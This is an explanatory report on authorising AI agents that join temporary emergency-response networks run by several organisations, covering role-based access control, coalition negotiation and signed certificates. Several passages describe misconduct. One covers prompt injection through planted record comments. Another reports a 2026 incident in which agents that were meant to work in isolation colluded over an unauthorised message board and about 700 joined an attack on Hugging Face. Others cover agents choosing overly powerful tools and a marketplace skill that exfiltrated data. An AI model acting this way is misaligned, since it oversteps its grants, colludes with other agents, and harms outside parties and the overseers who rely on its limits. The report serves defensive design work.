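# Access control for AI agents that join temporary response networks run by several organisations

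## Temporary response networks and the AI agents admitted to them

Access control is the part of computer security that determines who may do what with which data and systems. Inside one organisation, responsibility is clear because the same body employs the users, holds the files and writes the rules. This is no longer true during a flood, an epidemic or a large cyberattack, when organisations that normally keep their systems apart connect them for days or weeks and people from one read the records of another. Researchers call such an alliance a dynamic coalition, a temporary group of independent organisations that share resources for one purpose and whose membership changes while the group lasts. When the purpose is to handle an emergency, the shared computer systems and data make up a response network. Each member organisation keeps the final say over what it contributes.

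A member may now want to bring an AI agent as well as its staff. An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, such as database queries or messages, to reach a goal someone gave it. The other members then have to decide, perhaps within hours, what the agent may read and do. Two bodies of research are relevant to that decision. Research on coalitions began around 2000 and was designed for human users, while research on authorising AI agents dates mostly from 2025 and 2026 and usually deals with a single organisation. Few studies have combined the two, so each finding has to be read with its original setting in mind.

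### An invented example: the flood network

In this hypothetical example, a river floods a county. The county emergency office runs a response network that a hospital group, a power utility and a relief charity have joined. The charity brings an AI logistics agent to match supplies to shelters. A contractor runs the agent and is therefore its operator, the organisation responsible for what the agent does. The county office admits the agent for 72 hours.

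| What the network holds | Owner | Bearing on the agent's task |
|---|---|---|
| Shelter counts | County office | Needed: how many people are where |
| Road closures | County office | Needed: which routes are open |
| Dispatch orders | County office | The agent's plans end up here, as proposals or as orders |
| Patient transfer lists | Hospital group | Not obviously needed, though transfers change what a shelter requires |
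| Substation maps | Power utility | Not obviously needed, though a shelter without power requires generators |

The hospital's lists and the utility's maps are the difficult cases because both are sensitive and an agent working as intended could have a good reason to read either.

### The dynamic coalition problem

The difficulty predates today's AI agents by some two decades. In *Information Sharing and Security in Dynamic Coalitions*, Phillips, Ting and Demurjian (2002) described a coalition that must form quickly and share information and resources to resolve a crisis, where both the haste and the sharing create security risks. They called this the dynamic coalition problem. They took their detailed examples from the US military, but the participants they had in mind also included NATO, local fire departments, the Red Cross and the press.

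The members and leaders of a response network change during a crisis. In one account of an earthquake, the military usually moves people to safety first, because it has the helicopters and all-terrain vehicles. The Red Cross and a United Nations force then house and protect the displaced. Doctors Without Borders deals with infectious disease, engineers install plumbing, and rebuilding eventually follows. Each handover changes who needs which information, so an access list may be out of date within a week.

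Partners in one crisis may be adversaries in another, perhaps at the same time. Phillips and colleagues add that countries and organisations cannot afford a separate information system for every crisis. The database that a partner reads this month will therefore still be in use after the partnership ends. The flood network has a milder version of this problem, because the contractor may work next year for a competitor of the power utility.

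Organisations in a response network cannot simply refuse to share information. In the three months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the reported death toll fell from 6,000 to 3,040. Phillips and colleagues, citing CNN, attribute most of the drop to duplicate reports and confusion in the first hours and days. They interpret this as a failure to manage and share information between responders.

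Their main case is the Global Command and Control System, the network US commanders used to follow a crisis in near real time. It joined 20 separate automated systems across more than 625 locations. Each user had one profile containing all their permissions, set according to position, supervisor and security clearance. Phillips and colleagues found that users had far more access than their posts required and that the profiles lasted indefinitely, much longer than any single crisis. Another weakness was that a host administrator built and maintained the profiles, while the security officer only confirmed clearances.

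They based this on their own knowledge of the system and did not count surplus permissions, so the case is evidence that excess permissions accumulate, but not of how many. The system was open only to US users, so the excess had built up inside one country's military before any foreign partner joined. A coalition that connected such a system to a shared network would presumably inherit the excess.

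Phillips and colleagues wanted to replace the profiles with roles, which are sets of permissions tied to a function in the crisis, and to add two kinds of limit. The first kind restricts when a permission applies. Junior planners, for example, scheduled military flights weeks ahead, and only senior planners could change a flight once it fell inside that window, but the software did not enforce this rule. The second restricts which values a user sees, so a partner could open the shared map of military units but see only the crisis area. In the flood example, the 72 hours are a limit of the first kind, and a road map cut to the flooded districts would be one of the second.

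### The basic vocabulary

A principal is any person, organisation or program that can receive access. In the flood network, the county office, a hospital nurse and the logistics agent are all principals. A resource is anything that needs protecting, such as the patient transfer lists. A permission covers one kind of operation on one kind of resource, so reading shelter counts and changing them are separate permissions.

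Authentication establishes who is acting, and authorisation determines what that principal may do. In a crisis, an authenticated agent may easily lack authorisation, because proving that it is the contractor's logistics agent gives the hospital group no reason to show it a patient list.

Zhou and Zhang (2026) distinguish grants from approvals in their survey of recent work, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*. In their usage, a grant delegates part of a user's authority to an agent under stated conditions and within the organisation's policy. In an approval, which is narrower, a named person explicitly confirms one sensitive operation or widens the grant. Zhou and Zhang also distinguish the tools an agent can invoke from the actions it is permitted to take. A network connection to the substation maps, for example, does not give an agent permission to use them.

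Permission at one boundary does not carry over to the next, either. Zhou and Zhang describe an assistant that prepares a report from approved records. It needs one permission to read the records and a second to send them to an outside service for processing, because sending them discloses them to another party. Whether it has permission must be checked again when it passes the draft to a reviewing agent or delivers the result. The logistics agent might therefore be allowed to read shelter counts inside the network but not to copy them to the contractor's own servers.

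Security engineers usually split the checking of a request between two components. The policy decision point works out whether the rules allow the request, and the policy enforcement point lets it through or blocks it. The prototype that Phillips and colleagues built shows the division at work, although they do not use these terms:

1. A user's program logs in, receives a list of the roles open to that user, and registers under one of them.
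2. If the user's allotted time has not run out, the program receives a token.
3. The program sends its request to a resource, for instance a database.
4. The resource passes the token, the role, the requested operation and its parameters to a separate security service, which checks them against the rules on identity, clearance, permitted values and time.
5. The resource returns the data only if the security service has approved.

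Here the security service decides whether to allow access, and the resource enforces that decision. This separation is useful in a coalition because a security officer can change a rule in one place without rewriting every database that depends on it. It is harder to settle which organisation's security officer should do this when the data belong to three organisations, as in the flood network.

Least privilege means that a principal should hold only the permissions its task needs. The command system's profiles violated this by granting more permissions than the task needed, and for longer.

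### What sets an AI agent apart

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, defines an agent as a system that works in a loop. A language model plans how to make progress, the surrounding software turns the plan into an action, the model receives the outcome, and the cycle repeats.

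The loop matters for access control because nobody specifies the sequence of actions beforehand. An ordinary route planner reads the same two tables each time it runs, so an administrator can work out its permissions from the code. The logistics agent starts from a goal, and may discover halfway through that a shelter has no refrigeration, look for insulin, and then look for a list of the people who need it. Zhou and Zhang point out that different paths to the same goal can use different resources and disclose different information, so permission for one path may not cover another. This makes least privilege harder to define, because the fewest permissions the task needs depend on the plan, and the agent picks the plan after it has been admitted.

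A second difference is that a language model takes in instructions and data as one stream of text, whereas conventional software keeps its control logic apart from the data it processes. If a volunteer types "send all the water to the school" into the comments field of a shelter record, the agent may treat the remark as information or as an order. Attackers can plant such text deliberately, a technique known as prompt injection. Zhou and Zhang's remedy is the principle that material an agent finds while working may inform its choices but must not add to its authority, though this is hard to enforce in software.

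Agents also act at machine speed, and Reid and colleagues warn that a failure can spread through a system faster than a person can step in. Copying makes this worse because an operator can start many instances from one specification, and they all share any flaw in it, whereas human workers make their own separate mistakes. It also complicates admission. If the contractor starts ten instances during a bad night, it is unclear whether the county office has admitted one agent or ten.

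An agent can also hand work to other agents. Reid and colleagues argue that a new instance should generally receive a subset of its parent's permissions and that somebody has to govern it for as long as it runs. According to Zhou and Zhang, a delegated agent can keep working after its parent has changed plan, and a stored result can remain after access to its source is lost. A message that the logistics agent queues in hour 71 of its stay might go out in hour 73, after its access has ended.

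Reid and colleagues list several practices for managing people that also apply to agents: narrow permissions, different parties to start and approve an important action, records of who did what, and checks on suppliers. Deterrence does not carry over, because nobody can dismiss an agent or hold it liable. Reid and colleagues therefore want an identifiable party to answer for each agent. Their report and Zhou and Zhang's survey are analyses of how agents work, and neither includes observations of agents in a joint emergency response.

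### What organisations have actually built

Emergency organisations routinely share some information. *EM-LINK sharing spatial data*, from the Australian Institute for Disaster Resilience, describes a project led in 2012 by a network of Australian emergency-mapping specialists. It combined the incident feeds of states and territories in one national tool for chief officers and federal agencies. The tool began with bushfire locations and warnings and later added some flood data. In the United States, however, fragmented sharing between response organisations is a "significant, longstanding challenge", according to an officer of the US Council of the International Association of Emergency Managers quoted in *As disaster costs rise, tech firms target emergency response* (Daftari, 2026).

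Two projects come closer to the flood network because both built access control for several emergency organisations at once. Emergency services in New South Wales were frustrated that they could not securely share photographs and camera footage in real time, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025). UTS and the company World Data Exchange responded with the Secure Multi-Org Data Sharing (SMODS) platform. Connectivity Innovation Network's *Secure Multi-Org Data Sharing (SMODS) Platform*, the funder's project page, describes a system in which each organisation keeps its own data and grants access by role, adjusted to the scenario or the level of emergency. Signed tokens let one organisation's server recognise another's users without merging their identity systems, and logs record who looked at what. The platform can also produce different versions of the same material for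 different users. Critical Comms' *Revolutionising emergency response with Secure Multi-Organisation Data Sharing* (2024) gives a "potential" surf-rescue scenario in which first responders might receive unblurred video with exact locations, while remote monitoring officers get a more private version.

The 12-month project ended with a demonstration on 4 December 2023. Its page also reports talks with government agencies about early adoption. The funder's 2026 award notice, *Secure Multi-Org Data-Sharing (SMODS) named finalist in the 2026 NSW iAwards*, mentions no use of the platform in an emergency. SMODS shows that engineers can build such a platform and that fire and surf-rescue services are willing to help shape it, but how well it would work during a flood lasting several days is unknown.

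The European project SecInCoRe worked on a larger scale. Its *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, describes a "common information space" where emergency services could search one another's documents. One part, RescueRoam, was a set of mobile wireless access points for disaster sites. A responder from any participating organisation would log in once with personal credentials and get access based on their role. The project tested its ideas in workshops and demonstrations. The final validation sessions included one in Rome in December 2016 with a representative of the Italian fire brigades and another in January 2017 with a representative of Italy's civil protection service. Users welcomed the idea, mostly for preparing plans and exercises, and the project focused mainly on planning and training. They also said that a high-level managing authority,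 which a coalition of equals may not have, would help them trust the system.

All of this concerns human users. SMODS uses AI to classify footage and assess risks, but that AI is part of the platform, not an outside participant requesting access.

AI is reaching emergency work. RAND's *AI and the Future of Emergency Management* (Jensen, Riposo and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,179 AI products from 717 companies that could support the field in the United States. Just over half were for response, and the market served some needs poorly, including coordination between organisations. Most state and local emergency offices appeared to be in the earliest stages of adoption, though the study looked at products and did not observe their use. Official figures may understate that use. Grist's *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* reports that most agencies forbid staff to use generative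 AI, but that experts believe many use it anyway. One county emergency manager published a chatbot's hurricane threat graphic that turned out to be meteorologically wrong.

The better-documented deployments are tools that people operate, or systems inside one organisation. Texas A&M (2026) reports that users from 63 agencies in 14 states and Puerto Rico have trained to use CLARKE, a program that grades storm damage building by building. The World Food Programme's chief data officer told Mukherjee (2026), in *AI is an accelerator, not replacement for humans*, that the agency uses AI to choose supply routes. This is close to the logistics agent's job, but the agency uses its own systems for its own operations.

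There appears to be no publicly documented case of an AI agent from one organisation joining a response network run by several, whether for a natural disaster or a cyber incident. Reid and colleagues call this arrangement federated governance, meaning that each organisation governs its own agents under rules that all have accepted. When they consulted companies in mid-2026, they found that systems of deliberately connected agents were rare even within a single firm. The companies were marketplaces, insurers, financial companies and start-ups, so the finding is only indirect evidence about emergency services.

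Published papers offer scenarios instead. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a hypothetical chemical release at a building that responders have already prioritised for medical evacuation. Software at the lead agency's command post reroutes every evacuation recommendation through a hazardous-materials review unless a human commander overrides the requirement. Agents of different agencies communicate as peers, while each agency governs its own. In *Agentic Communication Networks* (2026), a city's coordinating agent assembles a shuttle service, a delivery drone and other machines with different owners for a public event. The coordinator checks each candidate's identity, ownership and authority, binds it to a role for the mission, and ends the relationship when the work is done. This sequence would suit the logistics agent well if its role could be defined in advance.

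## Fixed roles and the assumptions they rest on

Role-based access control (RBAC) is the established way to settle access in advance. An administrator attaches permissions to roles such as "nurse" or "dispatcher" and assigns people to those roles. People hold permissions only through their roles. *Role-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues, 1996) set out the framework. *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001) combined it with other models in a draft for NIST, the US standards agency, and RBAC became an American national standard in 2004.

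Both papers define a user as a human being. They note that the definition could extend to autonomous agents, but leave that case aside for simplicity.

### The model

The basic model has four sets: users (U), roles (R), permissions (P) and sessions (S). Two relations connect users and permissions to roles:

- User assignment, UA ⊆ U × R, records which users hold which roles.
- Permission assignment, PA ⊆ P × R, records which permissions belong to which roles.

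A user can hold many roles, and the same permission can belong to several. A session is one user's spell of work, such as a login. During it the user switches on some or all of the roles they hold, and session s receives every permission that belongs to at least one active role:

permissions(s) = { p : (p, r) ∈ PA for some r ∈ roles(s) }

A county officer who has both the viewer and dispatcher roles can leave the dispatcher role inactive until they need to issue an order.

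Roles may also form a hierarchy, in which a senior role inherits all the permissions of a junior role. In a hospital, a physician inherits the permissions of a health-care provider, and a primary-care physician inherits from both. The hierarchy is a partial order, so two different roles cannot inherit from each other.

Separation of duty divides a sensitive job so that no one can complete it alone. In the NIST draft, a static rule is a pair (rs, n), where rs is a set of roles, n is at least 2, and no user may hold n or more roles from the set. For example, an organisation with four purchasing roles could set n = 3 to stop anyone from holding three of them. A dynamic rule has the same form but covers only active roles. Someone may be both cashier and cashier supervisor, for instance, but must stop acting as cashier, and so close the cash drawer, before acting as supervisor. In the flood network,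 a static rule with n = 2 over "plan deliveries" and "approve deliveries" would stop the logistics agent from holding both.

A role resembles a user group, but a group is usually only a list of people. On a Unix computer, it is easy to look up who belongs to a group, but finding out what the group may do generally means searching the whole file system. Sandhu and colleagues expect a role's members and permissions to be about equally easy for an administrator to find, and a few people to control both.

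A job title can serve as a role, but the two often differ. The role of duty physician passes from one doctor to the next at each shift while their titles stay the same. A task is a single piece of work, such as getting insulin to the school shelter tonight. RBAC determines which operations a person may perform and leaves their sequence to other mechanisms, so it cannot by itself ensure that someone checks a delivery plan before it becomes an order.

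### Roles outlast the people who fill them

RBAC saves work because an organisation's functions usually change more slowly than its staff. When a nurse leaves, the administrator changes one assignment and leaves the role unchanged. Sandhu and colleagues cite a NIST study of 28 organisations, which found that the permissions in roles changed more slowly than the people holding those roles. Kurki and Sihvonen (2012), in *Operative vs. Technical Role Management in Emergency Organizations*, call this the "key RBAC hypothesis".

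The hypothesis is already weak for people in a crisis, because handovers like those after an earthquake change the responsibilities themselves. Kurki and Sihvonen, who did ethnographic fieldwork in emergency organisations, distinguish roles in a computer system from the operative roles that commanders assign as events unfold. A flood commander can put the charity in charge of insulin with one radio call, but the charity's permissions stay the same until an administrator edits them. They think RBAC still needs improvement before it can work in a dynamic environment.

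With AI agents, the users change quickly too. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, engineers designed today's identity systems for people with stable roles and fairly predictable patterns of access, not for short-lived agents. The logistics agent stays for 72 hours, and the contractor may start or replace instances within that time.

Many company agents run on the account of the employee who built them, and their access may stay the same when that employee changes roles, according to the vendor Nudge Security in Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (2026).

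Supporters of RBAC can argue that a role only has to be stable while the network uses it. The time-limited roles of Phillips and colleagues suit this, because a security officer can create and alter them during the crisis. A role called "relief logistics, 72 hours" would work in the flood network, provided someone is free to edit it during the flood. But most of the usual saving in administrative work is lost, because a role that one agent holds once, for three days, is little more than a named list of permissions.

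### Everyone in a role needs the same access

A shared role gives two members of the charity's logistics team the same permissions, even if one supplies shelters and the other supplies a hospital. The unneeded access may be tolerable inside one organisation. In a response network, it often covers another member's data, and the hospital group will object if a driver who delivers blankets can open its patient transfer lists. The assumption that everyone in a role needs the same access therefore fails for people as well as agents. The mismatch between permissions and tasks is greater for an agent because it may work through dozens of different tasks in an hour.

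Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, measured how much department roles reduce an agent's exposure. The test used 600 written tasks from an invented company with six departments and 15 permissions, each task labelled with the fewest permissions it required. Noyan weighted the permissions by risk and used an agent that held all 15 as the baseline. Restricting the agent to its department's permissions removed 27.9% of the weighted exposure. Adding a small language model that read each task description and predicted the permissions needed raised this to 84.4%, removing more than three-quarters of the exposure that the department role had left.

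With the extra precision, the agent lost at least one permission it needed in 21% of the 100 tasks held back for testing, above the 10% limit Noyan had set beforehand. The exposure figure includes these mistaken removals as gains. The departments were also very broad roles. Narrower ones, such as "shelter supply" and "hospital supply", would presumably close part of the gap, but an administrator would have to define more roles.

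### How quickly roles multiply

Suppose the flood network wants a separate role for every combination of facts that affects access. It has four member organisations. Allow five functions (logistics, medical transport, shelter management, power restoration and public information), three phases (rescue, sheltering and recovery) and two levels of sensitivity. The number of roles is then

4 × 5 × 3 × 2 = 120.

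The total of 120 roles is an upper limit, because the charity will not restore power. But a fifth organisation would add up to 30 roles, and separate roles for people and AI agents would double the original 120 to 240.

In this model, a session receives the combined permissions of all its active roles. Defining only 4 + 5 + 3 + 2 = 14 roles, one for each organisation, function, phase and level, and having each user switch on four at once would therefore grant too many permissions. For example, switching on "logistics" and "recovery phase" would give the agent every permission in both roles, when the aim was to give it only those they have in common.

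Large systems can have hundreds or thousands of roles. Sandhu and colleagues call managing them a formidable task, which often falls to a small team of administrators. The flood network would have to do this work in hours. Each of its five resources has one permission to read it and one to change it, which makes ten permissions in total. For 120 roles, the network would have to make 1,200 yes-or-no decisions about which role gets which permission.

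Hierarchies save some of this effort because the high-sensitivity version of a role can inherit permissions from the ordinary version. If each permission in a role also has a start and end date, the three phases no longer need separate roles and the total falls to 40. Attribute rules avoid multiplying roles because they check facts such as phase and sensitivity at every request.

### One authority defines what a role name means

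Sandhu and colleagues begin with a system in which only one security officer can change the roles. They later allow several administrators with limited areas of authority, but a chief security officer still oversees them. They consider this reasonable for a single organisation and do not directly address how separate units should deal with one another.

Coalitions break this assumption even without AI agents. Phillips and colleagues ask who creates a coalition's roles, who decides on the permissions and who assigns the users, and they regard these questions as political as much as technical. Members may also understand the same word differently. The paper retells a joke in which "secure" means blow the place up to the US Marines, drive out the enemy and occupy it to the Army, and make a down payment on it to the Air Force. In the flood network, a "logistics coordinator" may be free to redirect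 a truck at the charity but only to propose doing so at the county office. The contractor that runs the agent is not a member of the network and may use the title in a third sense.

At least one disaster-response system has nevertheless used roles to control access across national borders. *Using Web and Role-Based Access Control for Efficient Multinational Disaster Response* (Sanz, Aedo and Diaz, 2004) describes ARCE, a web application that coordinates countries supplying assistance after an emergency. It was meant to give them a quick, reliable and up-to-date channel through which any supplier could communicate with any other. The designers chose role-based access control with the differences between the suppliers' organisations in mind, and they used MARAH, a model built for web systems.

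ARCE is a useful precedent for defending roles, because one application with one role model can give each role name the same meaning for everyone. The flood network connects systems that belong to different members, who would first have to agree on which roles to recognise. The ARCE paper explains the model using the application's own access rules, so it is better evidence that such a design is possible than that it works well in a disaster.

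### The work is known well enough to fix permissions beforehand

Fixed roles assume that an administrator knows in advance what the work will be, and so can limit each role to the permissions the work requires. This assumption partly fails for people too, because they improvise in a crisis. But their training makes many of their requests foreseeable, and someone who lacks a permission can telephone and explain why they need it.

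Fixed permissions are even harder to define for AI agents. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) argues that listing every operation an agent may perform is infeasible, and recommends using existing access rules to limit the resources it can reach. An administrator who tries to set fixed permissions anyway may grant too much access, which creates a risk, or too little, which makes the agent fail, as *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) describes.

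In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) give the example of a programmer who connects an AI assistant to GitHub, a service that stores software projects, using an older type of access token with broad scope. The assistant can then use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every project the programmer can access. It needs two read-only tools to summarise one project's open issues. A token restricted to reading that project would be suitable for this task but not for the next one, repairing a broken build, which involves writing code.

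Many organisations give an agent broad access at first and plan to narrow it once they understand the agent better. "But that day rarely comes", says Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio in Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (2026). The flood network would hardly have time to narrow the agent's access, since the agent leaves after three days.

A role can set an upper limit on an agent's access even when nobody knows the agent's exact needs in advance. The county office can't foresee every delivery, but it can know that a logistics agent should never alter the substation maps. Noyan's design uses roles this way and sets narrower limits for each task within them.

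Time-limited activation can also help. Ferraiolo and colleagues favour dynamic separation of duty partly because permissions then last no longer than the duty requires. But the basic model lets users decide which of their roles to switch on, so the logistics agent would be choosing its own permissions, perhaps after reading an instruction that an attacker had planted. An official or a separate program would have to make that choice instead.

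### Human limits keep spare permissions in check

In practice, organisations depend on the assumption that anyone the system lets in will behave predictably, although this is not part of the formal model. Security designers long made the same assumption and treated authorisation as a stand-in for trust, according to *SoK* (2025), a review of trust and authorisation in AI agents.

People hold far more access than they use. *The 96% Blind Spot* (2026), by the security vendors Oso and Cyera, reports that 2.4 million workers left 96% of their 3.6 billion permissions unused. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) gives the period as 90 days. The vendors argue that time, judgement and professional accountability limit the damage any one person can do with the unused access, but that none of these restrains an agent.

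Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 language-model agents chose a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30% of cases. This supports the concern, but not the vendors' stronger claim that agents will use every capability available to them. The other five agents did so less often, and choosing an overly powerful tool for a job is different from trying every tool.

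A crisis probably weakens the restraints on people without removing them. A volunteer on a first night shift may be tired and poorly trained, but still works at human speed and answers to someone. This assumption therefore fails mainly for AI agents.

The usual argument for roles here is that an administrator can easily look up what a user may do and remove excess permissions before anyone uses them. The NIST draft only partly supports this. Ferraiolo and colleagues require a product to show which users hold a role and which roles a user holds. They did not make listing a role's permissions a core requirement, because many well-accepted systems could not do it. The county office might therefore know all the agent's roles without knowing what one of them lets it access in the hospital's database.

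### How many unneeded permissions deployed agents hold

The most useful number would be the share of a deployed AI agent's permissions that its tasks do not need. Nobody appears to have published it, though related measurements are available.

In *SkillScope*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 68,312 "skills", bundles of instructions and code that people download to extend an agent. They generated tasks for suspicious skills and ran each skill with and without the suspect action. An action counted as excessive if the user's request did not authorise it or if the task succeeded without it. By this test, 6,590 skills, just under 10%, took excessive actions. One, advertised as a work-session tracker, also collected network settings and command history to send to outsiders. The study covered skills offered on public marketplaces, so it does not show which permissions working agents hold.

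The security company Arrakis analysed thousands of agents in its customers' systems over 12 weeks. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (2026) reports that about 76% of the enabled agents had not run for 60 days but still had their access. Some agents run only once a quarter, but that would not explain the 44% that had not run for 180 days. Much of this access is presumably unnecessary. The figures do not measure how much unnecessary access the active agents had.

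Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) reports that most of the 228 professionals in a Cloud Security Alliance survey agreed that agents often receive more access than their tasks require. IT Brew's *Most organizations have agents acting outside of intended scope* covers a survey of 202 technology and security leaders for the vendor Cequence. In that survey, 48.5% were very confident that their agents had no excess access, but only 32.7% said they gave agents least-privilege access in the first place.

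The 96% result suggests that an agent that takes over an employee's whole account starts with far more permissions than it needs. This is an inference from people, and an unused permission may still be needed. For example, the permission to order an evacuation can go unused for years.

Ordinary software can also have more permissions than it needs. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) reports that the developers of 789 cloud applications had granted 538,390 permissions where the code required 1,896. Fewer than half of the applications had any surplus, however, and much of the total came from wildcards, which are rules that grant everything matching a pattern. A count of an agent's surplus permissions would need similarly careful interpretation, since thousands of harmless permissions may matter less than a single permission to issue dispatch orders.

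### Separation of duty involves independent parties

Separation of duty is meant to ensure that fraud or a major error requires several people to collude. To make collusion less likely, Ferraiolo and colleagues describe giving the separate tasks to people with "different skills or divergent interests". Sandhu and colleagues add that each human being must have exactly one user identifier. Otherwise, one person could do both halves of a job under two names.

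For people in a crisis, the main threat to this rule is a shortage of staff. At night, the same officer may have to plan a delivery and approve it. When two people are available, though, they can still judge the plan separately, and an approver from another organisation may be more independent than a colleague.

AI agents can satisfy the rule while defeating its purpose. If the contractor starts one instance to plan deliveries and another to approve them, the system registers two users, which satisfies the static rule with n = 2. But both instances may run on the same model and miss the same problems. *AI Security Priorities* holds that assigning an action and its review to separate agents provides weaker security than assigning them to separate humans, though this is a judgement, not a measured result.

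METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated a 2026 incident involving about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation during OpenAI security tests. The agents communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 later took part in an attack on the company Hugging Face, according to Help Net Security. One agent noted in its recorded reasoning that the attack was outside the intended scope, then gave its peers' participation as a reason to continue. The incident did not test a planner against a reviewer, and some 500 agents did not take part in the attack, but it is a reason not to assume that agents are independent just because they were started separately.

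Two copies of one model can still be useful. *Deny Without Disabling* (2026) points out that copies with the same weights need not share the same context, so each can work from different information. If only the planner reads the comments on shelter records, an instruction planted there does not reach the reviewer directly, although the planner might pass it on in its plan. A second copy therefore protects better against bad input than against a flaw in the model itself.

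The network could keep the RBAC rule but count all agents from one operator as a single user. Approval would then have to come from a county officer, or from an agent that another organisation runs on a different model. The officer may be a weak safeguard on a busy night, because someone who receives hundreds of requests in a shift is unlikely to examine each one. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts, though many of those approvals may have been correct.

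## Agreeing on access between organisations

The county office, the hospital group and the utility in the flood network each control their own resources, and no chief security officer can define "logistics coordinator" for all of them. An outsider therefore gets access only if the owner of a resource honours a grant that someone else made. In the early 2000s, researchers developed two ways to arrange such access. Members can negotiate one agreement covering everything they share, or each member can sign separate statements about whom it trusts for what, which software combines when a request arrives.

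Both approaches depend on digital signatures. An organisation signs a statement with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A credential is a signed statement that proves an identity, an attribute or a grant. The researchers did not test their designs on AI agents.

### One agreement that every member signs

The most complete set of tools for a single agreement comes from Bobba, Gavrila and colleagues (2005), in *Administering Access Control in Dynamic Coalitions*. Their tools revolve around a common access state, which sets out the permissions each member has to the coalition's shared resources. In their example, three US defence and intelligence agencies respond to a threat and invite a county's emergency division to join them, and the county leaves once the threat is over. Negotiation takes five steps:

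1. Members state their constraints. Everyone knows the global constraints, but a member can keep local ones private.
2. Each member lists the resources it is willing to share and the access rules for them.
3. Any member's administrator composes a proposal for the common access state and sends it to the others.
4. The other administrators use the software to check the proposal against the global constraints and their own private ones. They then vote on it or propose an alternative.
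5. Once all agree, every administrator signs. Each member's software verifies the signatures and turns the abstract permissions into settings on real servers.

*A Model for Access Negotiations in Dynamic Coalitions* (Khurana and Gligor, 2003) gives examples of the constraints. One requires every member to have at least one user who can audit each jointly run application. Another limits the number of people in a sensitive role. A member may also refuse to share anything until it gets a particular resource in return. In the flood network, the hospital group could have a private rule against showing any outsider both a patient's name and the shelter they are going to. If a proposal broke that rule, the other members would see only that the hospital group had voted no.

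Constraints can leave more than one acceptable answer. Khurana and Gligor describe three airlines that want to pool six types of route. They agree that an airline that is the only one with a type must share it, and that if several have the same type, the one with the fewest routes of that type supplies it. These rules settle five of the six types. Two airlines have five routes each of the sixth type, so the airlines have to choose which of the two supplies it. A proposal passes if every airline votes for it, and otherwise another round begins. If they reach the agreed number of rounds without a result, they have to reconsider what the coalition is for.

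Khurana and Gligor also prove that if a negotiation starts in a state that satisfies their security conditions, every permitted step preserves those conditions. The proof assumes that members are honest about their resources and policies and understand roles in the same way. Members of an emergency coalition are probably mostly honest, but they are less likely to share an understanding of roles.

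### Certificates and jointly held keys

A server still needs evidence about the requester. In the 2005 design, each member runs a certificate authority that signs statements about roles. Suppose a hospital nurse needs the county's road closures. She sends her identity certificate to the county's authority. The authority checks that the common access state gives her the role she asks for, then returns an attribute certificate naming that role. When she opens the road map, the county's server checks the certificate's signature, its expiry date and the list of withdrawn certificates. It then checks with the policy decision point whether the role permits the request.

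Some resources belong to the coalition as a whole, such as joint reports or an application that audits whether members follow the rules. Khurana, Gavrila and colleagues (2003), in *Integrated Security Services for Dynamic Coalitions*, explain that a departing member takes its own resources but must leave the joint ones. A log of all deliveries would be a natural joint resource in the flood network, because the charity's deliveries should stay on record after it leaves.

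No member should be able to change the access rules for a joint resource alone. Bobba and colleagues therefore use a signing key that no member ever holds in full. The members jointly generate a number N, the product of two primes that none of them knows, and each member i receives a share dᵢ of the private key d. To sign a certificate M, each member computes Sᵢ = M^dᵢ mod N and sends the result to a coordinator. If the shares add up to d, multiplying the partial results gives the full signature:

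S₁ × S₂ × … × Sₙ mod N = M^(d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) mod N = M^d mod N

In this version every member has a veto, but a single unreachable member can also block all new certificates. The design allows a variant in which any t of the n members can issue a certificate together. With four members and t = 3, the flood network could keep issuing certificates after the utility's office lost its connection. However, three members could then overrule the fourth.

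When a member organisation leaves a coalition, an administrator can withdraw all its users' certificates in one operation. The same tool can remove selected users, or remove a member's users from one role only. Bobba and colleagues considered it too blunt to stop trusting the departing member's identity certificates altogether, because that member may still be working with a remaining member in another coalition. The remaining members may also have to renegotiate if the departing member takes away something essential. Khurana and Gligor treat an expulsion as the formation of a new coalition without the expelled member.

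### How long the tools took, and who could use them

Bobba and colleagues timed their tools on a coalition of three members. Each member had 50 users and shared ten applications through ten roles, and the three jointly ran another ten applications.

| Event | Generating the joint key | Importing the agreement | Issuing or withdrawing certificates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three members set up a coalition | 41 min | 11 min | 32 min | 84 min |
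| A fourth member joins | 46 min | 16 min | 25.5 min | 88 min |
| One of four members leaves | not needed | 11 min | 6 min | 17 min |

The 17-minute figure for a departure applies only if the departing member gives up its share of the key. If the others want a new key, a departure takes about as long as a join. They need a new key once more than half of the members who generated the old one have left, because those former members could combine what they know and reconstruct the old key.

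None of these times include negotiation, so the 84 minutes start after everyone has agreed. Bobba and colleagues left negotiation out because it depends largely on decisions made outside the software. Computers have become much faster since 2005, but the 1,024-bit keys used in the test would now be too short.

The team demonstrated the tools in June 2004 at the Joint Warrior Interoperability Demonstration, a US military event that simulated operations with homeland security partners. A graphical display and illustrated step-by-step guides helped users with little knowledge of security learn the common tasks quickly. But they had expected a single program and were intimidated by the several separate windows. During training they also discovered a flaw by accident, when starting the main program more than once left its stored data in an unknown state. Bobba and colleagues concluded that the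 tools did what the evaluators expected but were less effective than hoped, because people needed to understand the underlying technology to use them well. County staff responding to a flood would have even less time to learn it.

### Chains of signed delegations

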